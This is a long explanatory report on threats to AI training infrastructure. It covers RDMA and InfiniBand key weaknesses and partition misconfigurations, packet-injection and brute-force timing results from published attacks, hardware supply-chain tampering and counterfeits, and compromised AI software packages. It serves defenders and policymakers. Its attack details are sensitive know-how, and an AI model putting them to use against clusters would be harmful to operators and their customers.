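B's card accepts a packet only if it names an existing queue pair, comes from the expected network address and carries the next 24-bit sequence number. *Bedrock*, by Xing, Hsu and colleagues, explains that the rkey must also be valid and the memory address must lie inside the registered region. If a check fails, the card drops the packet without telling the program. The card accepts packets from any sender that supplies the right numbers.

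This also makes it hard to find a culprit afterwards. For example, if many clients can write to a data store and one writes false data, the store's software can't identify which client did it, because it never handled the request (Tsai and Zhang, 2019, *A Double-Edged Sword*).

### Why firewalls miss this traffic

A firewall on a server is part of the operating system or a program that relies on it. It can see the ordinary connection in step 3, but not the RDMA packets that follow, because they bypass the operating system. Encryption software such as TLS misses them for the same reason. *RoCE BALBOA* (2025) adds that RoCEv2, the usual form of RDMA over Ethernet, has no encryption of its own, so the data and the headers, which contain the rkey, cross the network unencrypted.

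Inavolu and Hasan describe what this can expose in AI services that process a customer's prompt on one server and write the answer on another. The first server sends the second a KV cache, a large set of numbers the model computed from the prompt. Anyone who taps the network or controls a switch on the way can copy the cache.

An operator could put firewalls inside the network instead, but they would have to keep up with the traffic. If each of 1,024 accelerators has a 400-gigabit-per-second connection, a common speed, the cluster can generate about 410 terabits per second. Inspecting all of it would take more than 4,000 firewalls that each handle 100 gigabits per second. The Foundation for American Innovation warns that monitoring methods from enterprise networks may be infeasible at such speeds. It also notes that an operator who detects an attack has to weigh containing it against losing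 computing time.

### InfiniBand's keys

On an InfiniBand network, a central program called the subnet manager finds every device, assigns it an address, calculates routes and sets which devices may communicate. Several kinds of key protect this configuration. The table's descriptions are based on SemiAnalysis.

| Key | What it protects | What can go wrong without a proper one |
|---|---|---|
| P_Key (partition key) | Which devices can see each other | A tenant can reach other customers' machines |
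| M_Key (management key) | The settings of each device | A tenant with administrator rights can change them |
| SA_Key | Sensitive requests to the subnet administrator, which holds the records of the network | A tenant can add or remove records |
| R_Key (the rkey) | A registered region of memory | A tenant who guesses it can read or change the memory |

InfiniBand has other keys for special functions. For example, some InfiniBand switches add up gradients in transit between nodes during training, and the AM_Key limits this work to approved switches.

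A P_Key has 16 bits. The lower 15 identify the partition, and the top bit shows whether membership is full or limited. Two devices can communicate if they are in the same partition and at least one of them is a full member. Every device starts in the default partition, number 0x7fff, where a full member has the key 0xffff. Providers often leave nodes in it as limited members so that the nodes can reach the subnet manager but not each other.

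P_Keys are not secret. The subnet manager gives each device a table of the partitions it belongs to, and the device drops packets from any other partition. The separation therefore holds only if nobody else can change the table, which the M_Key is meant to prevent.

SemiAnalysis used only a standard package of diagnostic tools to find two clusters where this had gone wrong. In one, the provider had created a separate partition, but the default partition was still active with full membership, and the SA_Key was not set correctly. A query to the subnet administrator returned 532 hostnames and endpoints, and the hostnames revealed other customers and internal partitions. The testers did not try to reach anyone's data, and told the provider to delete the default key and change the SA_Key.

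This seems to be a test from November 2025 that SemiAnalysis had already written about. The provider's marketing team later asked SemiAnalysis twice to remove or change the sentence about the visible endpoints, arguing that it could harm the brand and that engineers had fixed the keys by the end of 2025, but SemiAnalysis kept the sentence.

In the other cluster, the testers' four nodes were correctly set up as full members of an isolated partition, but they were also full members of the default partition, which contained every node on the network. The testers could find 80 nodes, yet their own four could not ping one another over InfiniBand. SemiAnalysis blames the partition setup for both problems but does not explain exactly why the pings failed. The provider had also set no M_Key, which may have contributed to the exposure because discovery tools rely largely on management packets, which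 are exempt from partition checks. The same provider could log in to every node as administrator with a single key, so anyone who stole that key could have done the same without exploiting a flaw in the network.

### Guessing the numbers

*ReDMArk* (Rothenberger, Taranov and colleagues, 2021) showed that RDMA's checks are weak even when the network is set up correctly. It covers four kinds of attacker: an ordinary user of another machine, an administrator of another machine who can forge packets, someone who controls part of the network, and malware on a legitimate client. Taranov and Rothenberger's code release lists ten vulnerabilities and six attacks.

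Most of the weaknesses come from predictable numbers. The cards assigned queue pair numbers in order, so an attacker could create a queue pair and infer that lower numbers were probably in use. Broadcom cards raised the rkey by 256 for each new region. Tsai and Zhang had found similar patterns in three generations of cards from Mellanox, now part of Nvidia, where the first 500 rkeys counted upwards. Many open-source programs also started their packet sequence at a fixed number. When the sequence number was unknown, an attacker could try every value in 10 seconds on a Mellanox card or 23 seconds on a Broadcom card, according to Xing and colleagues' summary.

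#### Attacks without administrator rights

*NeVerMore* (Taranov, Rothenberger et al., 2022) showed that an attacker who uses the same physical network card as the victim can inject packets into the victim's connection without administrator rights. The attack combines two design faults: the cards let any program create a queue pair with the same destination as somebody else's, and RDMA packets contain the destination's queue pair number but not the sender's. The receiving card therefore can't distinguish the attacker's packets from the victim's.

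The attacker must still send a packet with the right sequence number. Each connection stalled after 128 packets because the attacker never received an acknowledgment, but researchers tried all 2²⁴ numbers in 1.6 seconds by cycling through many connections. A full cycle returns the victim's counter to its starting value, so the attack goes unnoticed. They used this method to read and change data on remote disks connected through NVMe over Fabrics, a protocol for using another machine's drives over a network.

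Longer keys alone would have made most of this impractical. The table shows how long it takes to try every possible value at ten million packets per second, roughly the speed of the team's card.

| What the attacker has to find | Possibilities | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Sequence number | 2²⁴, about 17 million | 1.7 seconds |
| Sequence number and an rkey from 500 likely values | About 8.4 billion | 14 minutes |
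| Sequence number and a random rkey | 2⁵⁶ | 228 years |
| Two connection-manager keys that differ in one bit | 2³⁵ | 57 minutes |
| Two random connection-manager keys | 2⁶⁴ | About 58,000 years |

A lucky attacker needs less time than these upper limits. But a card can shut down a connection after a request with an invalid rkey, which would stop the theft and disrupt the victim's work.

The connection-manager keys come from a Linux component that opens and closes RDMA connections. To close one, a program has to present two secret 32-bit keys, one from each end. The component generated every key by combining a simple counter with a random number chosen once at startup, so consecutive keys usually differed in a single bit. The team created two connections of its own and had its tool guess their keys, which took less than an hour. From those keys it could work out the starting number and other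 users' keys on that machine. The cards did not break a connection after a forged request to close it, but every application accepted the request and closed the connection itself.

Another attack needs administrator rights, but works from a different machine. When a network is congested, the receiving card sends notices that tell the sender to slow down, and nothing protects these notices against forgery. Forged notices cut one connection from 2,713 megabytes per second to 0.04. A connection this slow could hold up an entire training job.

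Every tenant in a bare-metal cloud has administrator rights, so requiring them is little obstacle to an attacker. On InfiniBand, an attacker on another machine also has to take over the victim's network address, which most people believed only the subnet manager could assign. The team took over the address for a few seconds at a time, until the subnet manager detected the change and restored the correct address. An M_Key is meant to prevent such changes, but the provider had not set one in the audit's second cluster.

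#### Fixes

The simplest fix for the injection attack is a firmware update that forbids two local connections to the same destination, but this would slow connection setup and could let an attacker learn which destinations are in use. Adding the sender's queue pair number to each packet would be more robust, but would change the InfiniBand standard. Random rkeys would keep attackers from guessing valid ones and would not change the packets. Xing and colleagues put the checks into programmable switches. A switch can check that a packet comes from where its sender should be in the network, and can log memory accesses that are invisible to the server. This works with existing cards and programs, but requires switches that the operator can program.

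The newest card Taranov and colleagues tested was Nvidia's ConnectX-6 Dx. Many AI clusters now use later models, which may not assign numbers in the same way. The packet format omits the sender number, so newer hardware can't solve that problem without an extra check.

### Sharing a network card

The more serious attacks in *NeVerMore* assume that attacker and victim share a network card without virtualization. SR-IOV lets providers divide a card into virtual cards and give each container or VM its own. This separates addresses and permissions, but the virtual cards still share the physical card's processors and small internal memory.

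The network card's memory holds recently used keys and address translations. Requests take longer when the card has to fetch an entry from the server's main memory, so an attacker can time them to find out which entries the card holds. In 2019 *Pythia* used this to spy remotely on users of the ConnectX-4, a card then common in data centers. The attacker pushed the victim's entry out of the card, waited, and requested the same data. A quick answer meant that the victim had used the data in the meantime.

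More recent studies of network cards focus on attacks that slow down other tenants. *Noisy Neighbor* (2025) tested containers that shared a BlueField-3 DPU. One container could slow down the others by exhausting the card's caches and processing units with abusive requests, even though each had its own virtual card. The paper proposes a defense that monitors and classifies each container's use of the card, but it is still only a concept.

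*MTRDMA* (2026) limits how many queue pairs and memory regions each tenant can create. In its tests, an attack that filled the network card's cache reduced the victim's performance by 94.5%, and the limits cut the loss to 0.08%. The system needs no change to the kernel, drivers or firmware because it intercepts requests in ordinary software. It therefore assumes that the provider manages the environment where tenants' programs run, so it suits containers better than bare-metal servers, where a tenant could remove the software.

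Linux can limit each user's share of a network card's connections. Taranov and colleagues found that few administrators knew about this feature, and that without it any user could take all the connections and block everyone else on the machine, including the operating system.

### RDMA over Ethernet

InfiniBand separates tenants with partitions, while RDMA over Converged Ethernet (RoCE) uses the same methods as ordinary Ethernet networks. The older method is the VLAN, where switches mark each frame with the number of a virtual network. Large clouds mostly use VXLAN, which wraps a tenant's packet in another packet that carries a 24-bit network number. This allows about 16 million virtual networks, compared with roughly 4,000 for VLANs.

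The operator controls this separation, and its strength depends on what wraps the packets. If a switch does it, a tenant with full control of a server can forge anything inside the packet but can't choose the virtual network. If a DPU in the server does it, the separation is only as secure as the DPU, and a tenant may be able to take over a card that the provider left in its default mode. If the server's own operating system does it, a bare-metal tenant can change the virtual network number.

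SemiAnalysis considers it bad design for a provider to rely on firewalls to keep customers apart when its VXLANs are missing or faulty. Firewalls in the servers' operating systems would not filter RoCE traffic. SemiAnalysis also warns against letting tenants log in to shared switches, where they could change the virtual networks directly.

This separation limits the remote attacks in *NeVerMore*, because a forged packet can't reach a victim in another virtual network. It doesn't protect against an attacker in the same network, such as a compromised program in one of the customer's own containers. It also doesn't help in a storage service where customers have to reach the same servers.

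### NVLink

NVLink joins GPUs over much shorter distances, through switch chips called NVSwitches. A program on one GPU can read another's memory almost as if it were its own. Nvidia's Fabric Manager software sets up the connections, and there are no virtual networks and no packets for a host firewall to filter. When a provider splits an eight-GPU server among several VMs, the Fabric Manager programs the NVSwitches so that only GPUs in the same group can reach each other.

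When customers share an NVLink network, the provider has to control it. A customer renting a bare-metal server with eight GPUs may run the Fabric Manager, because no other customer uses those links. In newer systems, NVLink connects up to 72 GPUs in 18 servers across a rack. If the provider rents these servers to different customers, a mistake in grouping them or a flaw in the management software could expose one customer's GPU memory to another.

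Besides covert channels and spying between VMs, *NVBleed* demonstrated two attacks that let a spy learn about a victim's work across several GPUs. The attacks use delays on busy links and NVLink's traffic counters, and none of them reads the victim's data. Nvidia's position that untrusted customers do not share NVLink is reasonable for single servers, but it will be harder to maintain if providers divide whole racks among customers. *NVBleed* suggests that other links between accelerators may leak in similar ways, but it did not test any.

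### Encrypting the fabric

Encryption would keep someone who taps a cable from reading the traffic, and it would stop most forged packets if it also authenticates the sender. The encryption options differ mainly in which parties share a key.

| Option | What it covers | Who can still get around it | Availability |
|---|---|---|---|
| MACsec | Ethernet links, usually from one device to the next | Anyone who controls a switch that decrypts the traffic | Common in data-center switches and cards |
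| IPsec | Traffic between two network addresses | Another user of the same card | Network cards including the ConnectX-6 Dx |
| PSP | Single connections | Anyone who controls one of the two ends | Published by Google in 2022; needs support in the card |
| Ultra Ethernet transport security | Groups of machines that share a key, such as those running one job | A compromised member of the group | Optional part of a 2025 standard; needs new cards |
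| NVLink encryption | Traffic between GPUs | Someone who measures only timing or volume | Nvidia's Blackwell generation, with confidential computing |

Taranov and colleagues demonstrated the weakness of IPsec by injecting packets into another user's connection over an IPsec-encrypted link between two ConnectX-6 Dx cards. The attack worked because the administrator had set one key for each pair of addresses, so the card encrypted the attacker's packets with the same key as the victim's. PSP avoids this by giving each connection its own key. IPsec did stop an attacker on a different machine, and it would also have stopped the forged congestion notices.

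Ultra Ethernet is an industry effort to replace RoCE with a protocol designed for AI and scientific computing. None of the options in the table encrypts RDMA on native InfiniBand. Researchers have proposed sRDMA, an extension in which network cards encrypt and authenticate packets, but *NeVerMore* points out that it doesn't address congestion notices.

MACsec adds at most 32 bytes to a frame, which is 0.8% of a packet that carries 4,096 bytes of data. Its speed depends on whether the network card has dedicated encryption circuits, and there is little evidence on how fast it runs. Inavolu and Hasan claim in their slides that a DPU can encrypt RDMA traffic with MACsec at full line rate, but the slides contain no throughput measurements. Their DPU also runs RDMA in software, so the design is weak evidence for clusters where cards run it in hardware at 400 gigabits per second. To measure the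 effect on speed, an operator would have to run the same training job with encryption on and off.

Encryption also does not stop a customer from overloading a shared card, and it leaves the sizes and times of messages visible.

### Links between data centers

When several sites train one model together, some of the all-reduce traffic travels between them. Guo and Tomlinson warn that this exposes internal networks to public infrastructure, but they describe no actual attack on a link between sites. Dedicated fiber limits who can reach the link, but many kilometers of it run outside the operator's property.

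An eavesdropper could learn more than one might expect. In the simplest form of training, the weights after T steps are

w_T = w_0 − η (g_1 + g_2 + … + g_T)

where w_0 is the starting weights, η is the small multiple from the training cycle and each g is the averaged gradient of one step. Suppose two sites exchange their average gradients at every step. Someone who taps both directions of the link can compute every g, so one stolen checkpoint would be enough to keep a copy of the model up to date from then on. It would take considerable resources. If the model has a trillion weights at two bytes each, 10,000 steps put 20 petabytes on the link in each direction, and the attacker has to process them as they pass or store them. Real training uses more complicated update rules, and some methods exchange data much less often, but the principle is the same.

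An attacker who can alter the traffic could do worse damage by adding false numbers to a gradient, which would then enter every copy of the weights. RDMA's checksums would not reveal the change, because they are meant to catch accidental errors and anyone can calculate a valid checksum for altered data.

The delay that encryption adds matters least on links between sites. Light takes about five microseconds to travel a kilometer in fiber, so a message between sites 500 kilometers apart already takes 2.5 milliseconds, and hardware encryption adds very little to that. A pair of sites also has far fewer links to encrypt than the network inside either building. MACsec can protect a direct fiber between two switches, but a route through other companies' equipment needs encryption from one end to the other, such as IPsec.

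## Tampered, counterfeit and untraceable hardware

Encrypting a link gives little protection if someone altered the network card at one end before it reached the data center. Operators buy accelerators, boards, cables and cooling parts from factories, most of which they never visit, and several companies handle each part before delivery. Someone may tamper with a genuine product, for example by adding a chip to a board. Counterfeiters put a better product's label on a cheap or worn-out one, usually for profit rather than to spy. Hardware is untraceable if nobody can document who has owned or handled it, even if nothing is wrong with it.

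The public evidence for tampered, counterfeit and untraceable hardware is uneven. Guo and Tomlinson write that demand for AI hardware has created a "high-volume, concentrated, and poorly secured supply chain", but all the incidents they name involve software or models.

### From the factory to the rack

A company such as Nvidia designs an accelerator and sends the design to a foundry, a factory that makes chips for other companies. A packaging plant mounts the finished chip next to its HBM, another factory solders the package onto a board, and a server maker adds processors, network cards, a BMC and power supplies. The server then passes through shippers and perhaps resellers to technicians, who install it and later replace parts that fail. According to Eclypsium, one AI server can contain components from dozens of vendors, each with its own firmware.

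| Step | Who could alter the hardware | Skill needed | What might reveal it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip fabrication | Engineers at the design company or foundry | Very high | Microscope images that differ from the design |
| Packaging and testing | Plant staff, memory suppliers | High for a hidden change, low for selling rejected chips as good ones | X-rays, electrical tests |
| Board assembly | Factory staff, subcontractors, parts suppliers | Moderate | Photographs or X-rays that differ from a reference board |
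| Shipping | Carriers, customs officers, intelligence agencies | Moderate, plus knowing which box to open | Broken seals, unexplained delays |
| Resale | Brokers, earlier owners | Low for new labels, moderate for altered firmware | Serial numbers, firmware checks |
| Installation and repair | Technicians, contractors, other tenants of the building | Low to moderate | Cameras, inventories of parts |

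Changing the chip itself is hardest, but researchers have done it. In *A2: Analog Malicious Hardware* (2016), Yang, Hicks and colleagues at the University of Michigan added a tiny circuit to the finished layout of a processor. The circuit collects a little electric charge each time a chosen event occurs. If the event occurs often enough in quick succession, the circuit flips a bit that gives the attacker's program administrator rights. Ordinary tests are unlikely to trigger the circuit.

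A laboratory with the design files can find many such changes. In *Red Team vs. Blue Team* (2023), Puschner, Moos and colleagues compared electron-microscope images of four chips with their designs and found 37 of 40 deliberate changes. But the method destroys the chip and requires design files that buyers of accelerators don't get. Even the newest chip they tested had much larger features than current accelerators. According to IAPS, the secrecy of AI hardware designs also makes it hard for independent researchers to study side channels.

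Adding a part to a board takes much less skill. In 2019 the security researcher Monta Elkins soldered a chip about five millimeters wide onto the motherboard of a Cisco firewall, using tools that cost less than $200, according to WIRED. When the firewall started, the chip used the console port as an administrator would and enabled remote access. A factory that automatically photographs its boards would probably detect such a chip, unless the attacker controls the inspection or adds the chip afterwards.

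### Confirmed cases

Interdiction means intercepting a shipment and altering it before delivery. The best-documented example is in *No Place to Hide* (2014), where the journalist Glenn Greenwald published a 2010 document from the US National Security Agency. It describes how agency staff intercepted servers and routers bound for surveillance targets abroad, installed implants, repackaged the devices and sent them on. The agency chose particular recipients and did not need the manufacturer's help.

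In *US embeds trackers in AI chip shipments to catch diversions to China* (2025), Reuters cited unnamed people who said that US officials had hidden location trackers in some shipments, and occasionally inside the AI servers themselves. A tracker doesn't read a server's data, but anyone who can install one inside a server could also install something more harmful.

Counterfeiting is easier to prove because cases reach court. In 2024 a US court sentenced Onur Aksoy to six and a half years in prison for selling counterfeit Cisco network equipment. According to the Justice Department, counterfeiters in China had altered old or discarded devices to look like newer models, and some reached hospitals, schools and the military.

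Counterfeits can go unnoticed for a long time. For *The Fake Cisco* (2020), the security company F-Secure took apart two fake Cisco switches whose owner had noticed that they stopped working after a software update. The switches could bypass the check for genuine software, but F-Secure found no backdoor. This fits a profit motive, although the check would not have protected a customer who relied on it.

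Unlike counterfeiters, GPU smugglers have an incentive to disguise genuine products. In December 2025, US prosecutors described a ring that replaced Nvidia's labels on GPUs with those of a fictitious company.

There appears to be no publicly confirmed case of a spy implant in an AI server. That is only weak reassurance because, as American Security Project's *Securing the Stack* (2026) points out, operators rarely report physical intrusions.

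### The Supermicro allegation

In October 2018 Bloomberg Businessweek published *The Big Hack*, by Jordan Robertson and Michael Riley. It claimed that Chinese military agents had pressured or bribed factories into adding a chip about the size of a grain of rice to Supermicro's server motherboards. According to the article, the chip was connected to the BMC and could let attackers into the server, and the altered boards had reached almost 30 companies, including Amazon and Apple. Bloomberg relied on 17 unnamed sources.

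Amazon, Apple and Supermicro denied the story in detail. The US Department of Homeland Security and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said they had no reason to doubt the companies. Supermicro hired an outside firm to test samples of its boards, including types it had sold to Apple and Amazon, and the firm found no malicious hardware. Bloomberg did not retract the story and published further allegations in 2021.

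The attack is technically plausible, since a chip that changes what the BMC loads could do anything the BMC can. The test of samples could also have missed a small number of altered boards. But nobody has presented such a board in eight years, although the story said these boards had reached dozens of companies with skilled security staff. The allegation remains unproven and is poor evidence of how often such attacks happen.

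### China's questions about the H20

Fortune (2025) reported that China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, had summoned Nvidia to explain "backdoor safety risks" in the H20, an accelerator designed to comply with US limits on exports to China. The regulator was concerned that someone could track the chips and turn them off remotely.

China's public notice about summoning Nvidia over the H20 chip gave two reasons, according to Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks*. US lawmakers had called for tracking functions in exported chips, and unnamed American AI experts had supposedly revealed that Nvidia's tracking and shutdown technology was mature. Neither reason shows that the H20 contains such technology. The summons came only weeks after Washington reversed a ban on selling the chip to China, according to Reuters' *Nvidia denies backdoor risks in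 H20 AI chip amid China's cybersecurity concerns* (2025), so trade politics may have played a part.

Nvidia replied that its chips have no backdoors for remote access or control. In *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, it also argues that GPUs should not have such functions, which some policymakers have proposed to prevent misuse. Nvidia would lose a lot of business if a buyer found a hidden switch, which makes the denial credible but does not prove it. A buyer could watch the chip's network traffic for unexpected messages, but a switch that nobody has used yet might send none.

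### Scarcity and few suppliers

A buyer's strongest protection is the ability to refuse a delivery, but refusing is expensive when accelerators are scarce. If an operator can rent out each accelerator for $2 an hour, a new cluster of 1,024 loses about $49,000 in rent for every day it stands idle for inspection. If the operator sends servers back, replacements may take months to arrive. The operator therefore has a reason to accept a server with a broken seal or incomplete paperwork.

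Shortages also push buyers toward the gray market, where brokers resell hardware outside the manufacturer's approved channels. Export controls add to this trade. Tom's Hardware notes continuing claims of black-market GPU sales and reports that Nvidia's B300 accelerators recently turned up in a data center that China Telecom uses. A seller who has hidden a chip's route from customs can't give the next buyer an honest history of it. The chip's firmware may be outdated or altered, and the manufacturer may refuse to honor the warranty.

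Switching brands does not always change where the parts come from. TSMC in Taiwan makes the main accelerators of both Nvidia and AMD, and almost all HBM comes from three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. Chinese firms supply many of the less prominent parts. American Security Project names Victory Giant for printed circuit boards, Innolight for optical transceivers (which turn electrical signals into light for fiber cables), and Lingyi iTech and Feilong for liquid cooling. It warns that these parts could hide surveillance or disruptive technology but gives no example.

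Dependence on Chinese suppliers is a risk even when no hardware has been tampered with. TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* describes a 2025 report by the consultancy Gladstone AI. The report predicts that China would delay shipments of generators, transformers and other parts needed to repair a damaged data center. It also claims that an attack costing as little as $20,000 could put a $2 billion data center out of action for six months to a year, but the published version redacts the details, so outsiders can't check this claim.

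### Shared buildings and foreign equipment

Hardware is still exposed after installation, especially in colocation, where several companies lease racks in the same building and share its power, cooling and network connections. *The Global Data Center Boom Is a Gift to Spies* (Shah and Feldman, Lawfare, 2026) puts colocation at more than 90% of public data centers and about a fifth of global computing capacity.

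Shah and Feldman argue that an American company could be training its best models one rack away from a Chinese tenant bound by Beijing's intelligence laws. Space is so scarce that tenants accept whatever is available, and landlords rarely reveal who else is in the building. Short-term local contractors often do the maintenance, and servers are constantly moved in and out. A hostile tenant or technician could therefore plant a listening device or swap a part for an altered one, which Shah and Feldman consider much easier than a complicated hack. They expect it to be easiest outside the United States, where Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent are building in the same Southeast Asian markets as American firms.

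The article cites no case of a tenant tampering with a neighbor's servers. Its main example is a Chinese-owned facility in Wyoming that US officials shut down in 2024 because they feared surveillance of a nearby missile base. Companies that lease a whole building have no neighbors, although they still rely on the landlord's staff and contractors. The argument therefore applies best to smaller clusters in shared halls, and is stronger about technicians, who have a reason to open a server, than about neighbors.

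#### The shelved equipment rule

Shah and Feldman say the Commerce Department drafted limits on the sale of Chinese equipment for US data centers, which the Trump administration shelved in early 2026. This matches The Standard's *Trump pauses China tech bans ahead of Xi summit* (2026), a Reuters report based on unnamed sources. Those sources linked the decision to the October 2025 trade truce, in which China agreed to delay limits on rare-earth exports, and said leadership had told the responsible staff to focus on Iran and Russia. Commerce did not confirm this account and said it was actively using its powers against risky foreign technology.

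Critics in the report include David Feith, a former official in both Trump administrations, who warned that data centers could become "remotely controlled islands of Chinese digital sovereignty". One source said Commerce might revive some of the measures if relations with China worsened. IAPS had recommended such a rule and a full map of the parts that now come from China. It adds that products made elsewhere may also be vulnerable, so banning Chinese parts would not remove the risk.

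#### Carriers that kept their equipment

Removing a supplier can be harder than banning it. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates US telecoms, refused or revoked the licenses of China Mobile, China Unicom and China Telecom between 2019 and 2022. The House Select Committee on China's *Stranger Pings* (2026) found that the three carriers still had large operations in the United States. According to FDD (2026), they had kept routers and server racks and still rented space in secure data centers because the FCC's orders covered their services but not their equipment.

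The committee used subpoenaed company records, eight sworn interviews and network scans, which is far more evidence than most claims about foreign hardware have. ComplexDiscovery reports that Chinese officials and state media dispute the findings. Even if the equipment is there, a router in one room of a building does not give its owner access to a GPU cluster in another room, though it could observe any traffic that passes through it.

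In April 2026 the FCC advanced a proposal that could bar the three Chinese carriers from running US data centers (TelecomTV, *FCC votes for further crackdown on Chinese telcos and tech*). It also asked whether to stop American carriers from connecting with them. Trade groups objected to the broader measures, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Trade Groups Don’t Want Broad Interconnection Ban for Chinese Firms* (2026). NCTA, the cable industry's trade group, said its members would spend significant time and effort tracing the hidden ownership of business partners. A bill in Congress would add fines of $1 million a day, but Scott (2026), in *Banned Chinese Telecoms Still Hold Data Center Footholds, Prompting $1M-A-Day Penalty Bill*, considers it unlikely to pass before the current Congress ends.

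### Cost and likelihood

The main reason to doubt that hardware implants are common is that attackers have easier methods. Elkins's chip cost a few dollars, but a spy also has to get it past inspection and into the right server, then use it without anyone noticing the traffic. An attacker can get similar control remotely through an exposed BMC with a crackable factory password. If a buyer finds an implant, investigators may also be able to trace it to a factory, and that factory's country could lose export sales worth far more than the stolen data.

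These arguments are weaker when the attacker is a state targeting one well-protected facility. If the operator has patched its software and cut the servers off from the internet, altered hardware may be one of the few ways left to get in, and the NSA document shows that at least one government has found interdiction worth the effort. An ordinary GPU cloud is most likely to encounter counterfeits or used equipment with an unknown history, while implants are a more serious concern for a military site or a leading AI developer.

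### What each remedy would miss

A hardware bill of materials lists a product's components and their makers. It is most useful after someone discovers a problem, because an operator can look up which of its servers contain the affected part. A chain of custody records every person and company that handles the hardware, usually with serial numbers and tamper-evident seals. The NSA has repackaged devices it intercepted, so an intact box is weak evidence that nobody tampered with the hardware inside.

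Inspecting every server would be slow, so a buyer might take apart a random sample and compare it with a trusted reference. If a fraction f of a large delivery has been altered, and each inspection of an altered server has a probability d of finding the change, the chance that n inspections find at least one is about

P = 1 − (1 − f·d)ⁿ

If 100 servers in a delivery of 10,000 contain a counterfeit part and inspectors always recognize it, checking 299 servers at random gives a 95% chance of finding at least one. If inspectors recognize the part only half the time, the chance falls to 78%. If a spy has altered just one server, which can be enough to corrupt a whole training run, the chance is only 3% even with perfect inspectors. Sampling therefore works much better against counterfeits, which tend to come in batches, than against interdiction.

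An identity certificate lets a buyer verify who made a chip. The manufacturer stores a secret key in the chip and signs a certificate for the matching public key, so the buyer can test the chip with the same kind of random-number challenge that attestation uses. Recent Nvidia data-center GPUs have such certificates. A relabeled old GPU would fail the check, but a stolen or smuggled GPU would pass unless the manufacturer keeps a list of diverted chips and the buyer consults it.

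A buyer with a second supplier can more easily demand inspection rights or return a suspicious shipment, because it can buy elsewhere. But it has to maintain software and spare parts for two kinds of accelerator.

| Remedy | What it can catch | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware bill of materials | Parts from a banned or suspect maker | An extra chip that nobody listed, an altered genuine part, false entries |
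| Chain of custody | Swaps and unexplained stops between factory and rack | Changes at the factory, or by someone who can replace the seals |
| Inspection by sampling | Counterfeits or changes throughout a batch | One altered server, or a change inside a chip that X-rays don't show |
| Identity certificates | Counterfeit accelerators, and swaps if the buyer recorded the originals | A malicious chip design, an extra chip on the board, parts without certificates |
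| Second supplier | Nothing directly, but it limits how many servers one supplier's problem affects | Tampering at a foundry or memory maker that both suppliers use |

On November 16, 2026, the Commerce Department released a rule on Chinese companies' use of computing power in foreign data centers. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), exporters will have to keep records of how those data centers check their customers' ownership. The records could show that a data center serves a Chinese company, and perhaps expose some gray-market sales, but they would not show whether anyone had opened a server on its way to the data center.

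## Compromised packages, containers and model files

Public evidence of tampering is much stronger for software than for hardware. Between March and November 2026, attackers put credential-stealing code into official releases of at least three widely used AI packages, one of them twice. Such attacks reach AI data centers because most of the code in a training or inference job comes from outside the organization running it.

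### What one job loads

Suppose a company's engineers write a script of a few thousand lines for the 1,024-accelerator training job. Each node must also load everything else in this table.

| What the job needs | Examples | Who made it | Usual check before it runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Container base image | Linux with Nvidia's CUDA | Nvidia, Linux distributors | Name and version label |
| Drivers and container tools | Nvidia driver, NVIDIA Container Toolkit | Nvidia | Signature on the installer |
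| Python packages | PyTorch, DeepSpeed, everything they depend on | Companies and volunteers | Often just the name |
| Cluster tools | Slurm, Kubernetes, Ray | Open-source projects | Version number |
| Starting weights | An open model such as Gemma | Its developer, or someone who uploaded a copy | The hosting site's scan |
| Datasets | Web text, images, code | Very many people | Filters for quality |
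| Training script | The company's own | The company | Review by colleagues |

The company wrote only the software in the last row. The Python row is the longest in practice, because each package depends on others, which have dependencies of their own. All of this code runs with the script's permissions, so a single malicious package can read the script's keys to storage and outside services.

Guo and Tomlinson attribute the reliance on outside models and datasets to the scarcity of training data and the cost of training. They also mention NullBulge, a criminal group that poisoned code on GitHub and Hugging Face in 2024.

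### torchtriton

Most AI training code uses the PyTorch library. PyTorch's maintainers publish stable releases on the Python Package Index (PyPI), where anyone can upload a package. In 2022 they also ran their own index for nightly builds, which are test versions of the latest code. These builds depended on torchtriton, a small package that the maintainers published only on their own index.

In late December 2022, someone uploaded a package to PyPI with the same name as torchtriton, a dependency that PyTorch hosted on its own index for nightly builds. Pip, Python's standard installer, gave PyPI precedence over PyTorch's index, so people who used pip to install a nightly build on Linux got the uploaded package instead. This type of attack is called dependency confusion.

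PyTorch reported that the package collected SSH keys, up to 1,000 files from the user's home directory, and environment variables, where programs often keep passwords. The package sent this data out in DNS queries, which look up the address for a domain name and which many firewalls let through. The code ran only when a program imported the package, which PyTorch does not do by default, so many installations probably leaked nothing.

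Installations made between December 25 and December 30, when the maintainers learned of the package, were at risk. The maintainers then switched to a new name and registered a placeholder for it on PyPI. The package's author claimed to have had no malicious intent and to have deleted the data (Wiz, 2022), but outsiders cannot verify the deletion.

### LiteLLM, March 2026

Most malware on PyPI comes as a new package with a misleading name. In January 2025, for example, the security company Positive Technologies found two fake packages, "deepseeek" and "deepseekai", that stole environment variables from people looking for DeepSeek's software. Attackers now also add malware to real packages that already have many users.

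LiteLLM is an open-source program that lets other software use models from many providers through one interface. It often holds a company's keys to all of those providers. On March 24, 2026, attackers published two malicious versions of it on PyPI.

Datadog's *LiteLLM and Telnyx compromised on PyPI* (2026) traces the campaign to March 19, when the attackers compromised Trivy, a scanner that checks software for known vulnerabilities. They got into LiteLLM through its release pipeline, the automated system that tests and publishes each version, which ran Trivy. In *Security Townhall Updates*, Dholakia and Jaff (2026), LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer, name three mistakes that turned this into a breach.

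- The pipeline did not fix which version of Trivy it used.
- Every step of the pipeline shared one environment, so the scanner could read secrets that only the publishing step needed.
- Those secrets included long-lived passwords for PyPI.

The attackers used a stolen password to upload their versions straight to PyPI. They did not change the source code on GitHub, so a customer who reviewed it would have found nothing wrong.

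The malware searched for cloud credentials, SSH keys, Kubernetes tokens and database passwords. In version 1.82.7, it was in LiteLLM's gateway code. Version 1.82.8, published 13 minutes later, added a .pth file, which Python processes every time it starts, so the malware ran even if no program on the machine used LiteLLM.

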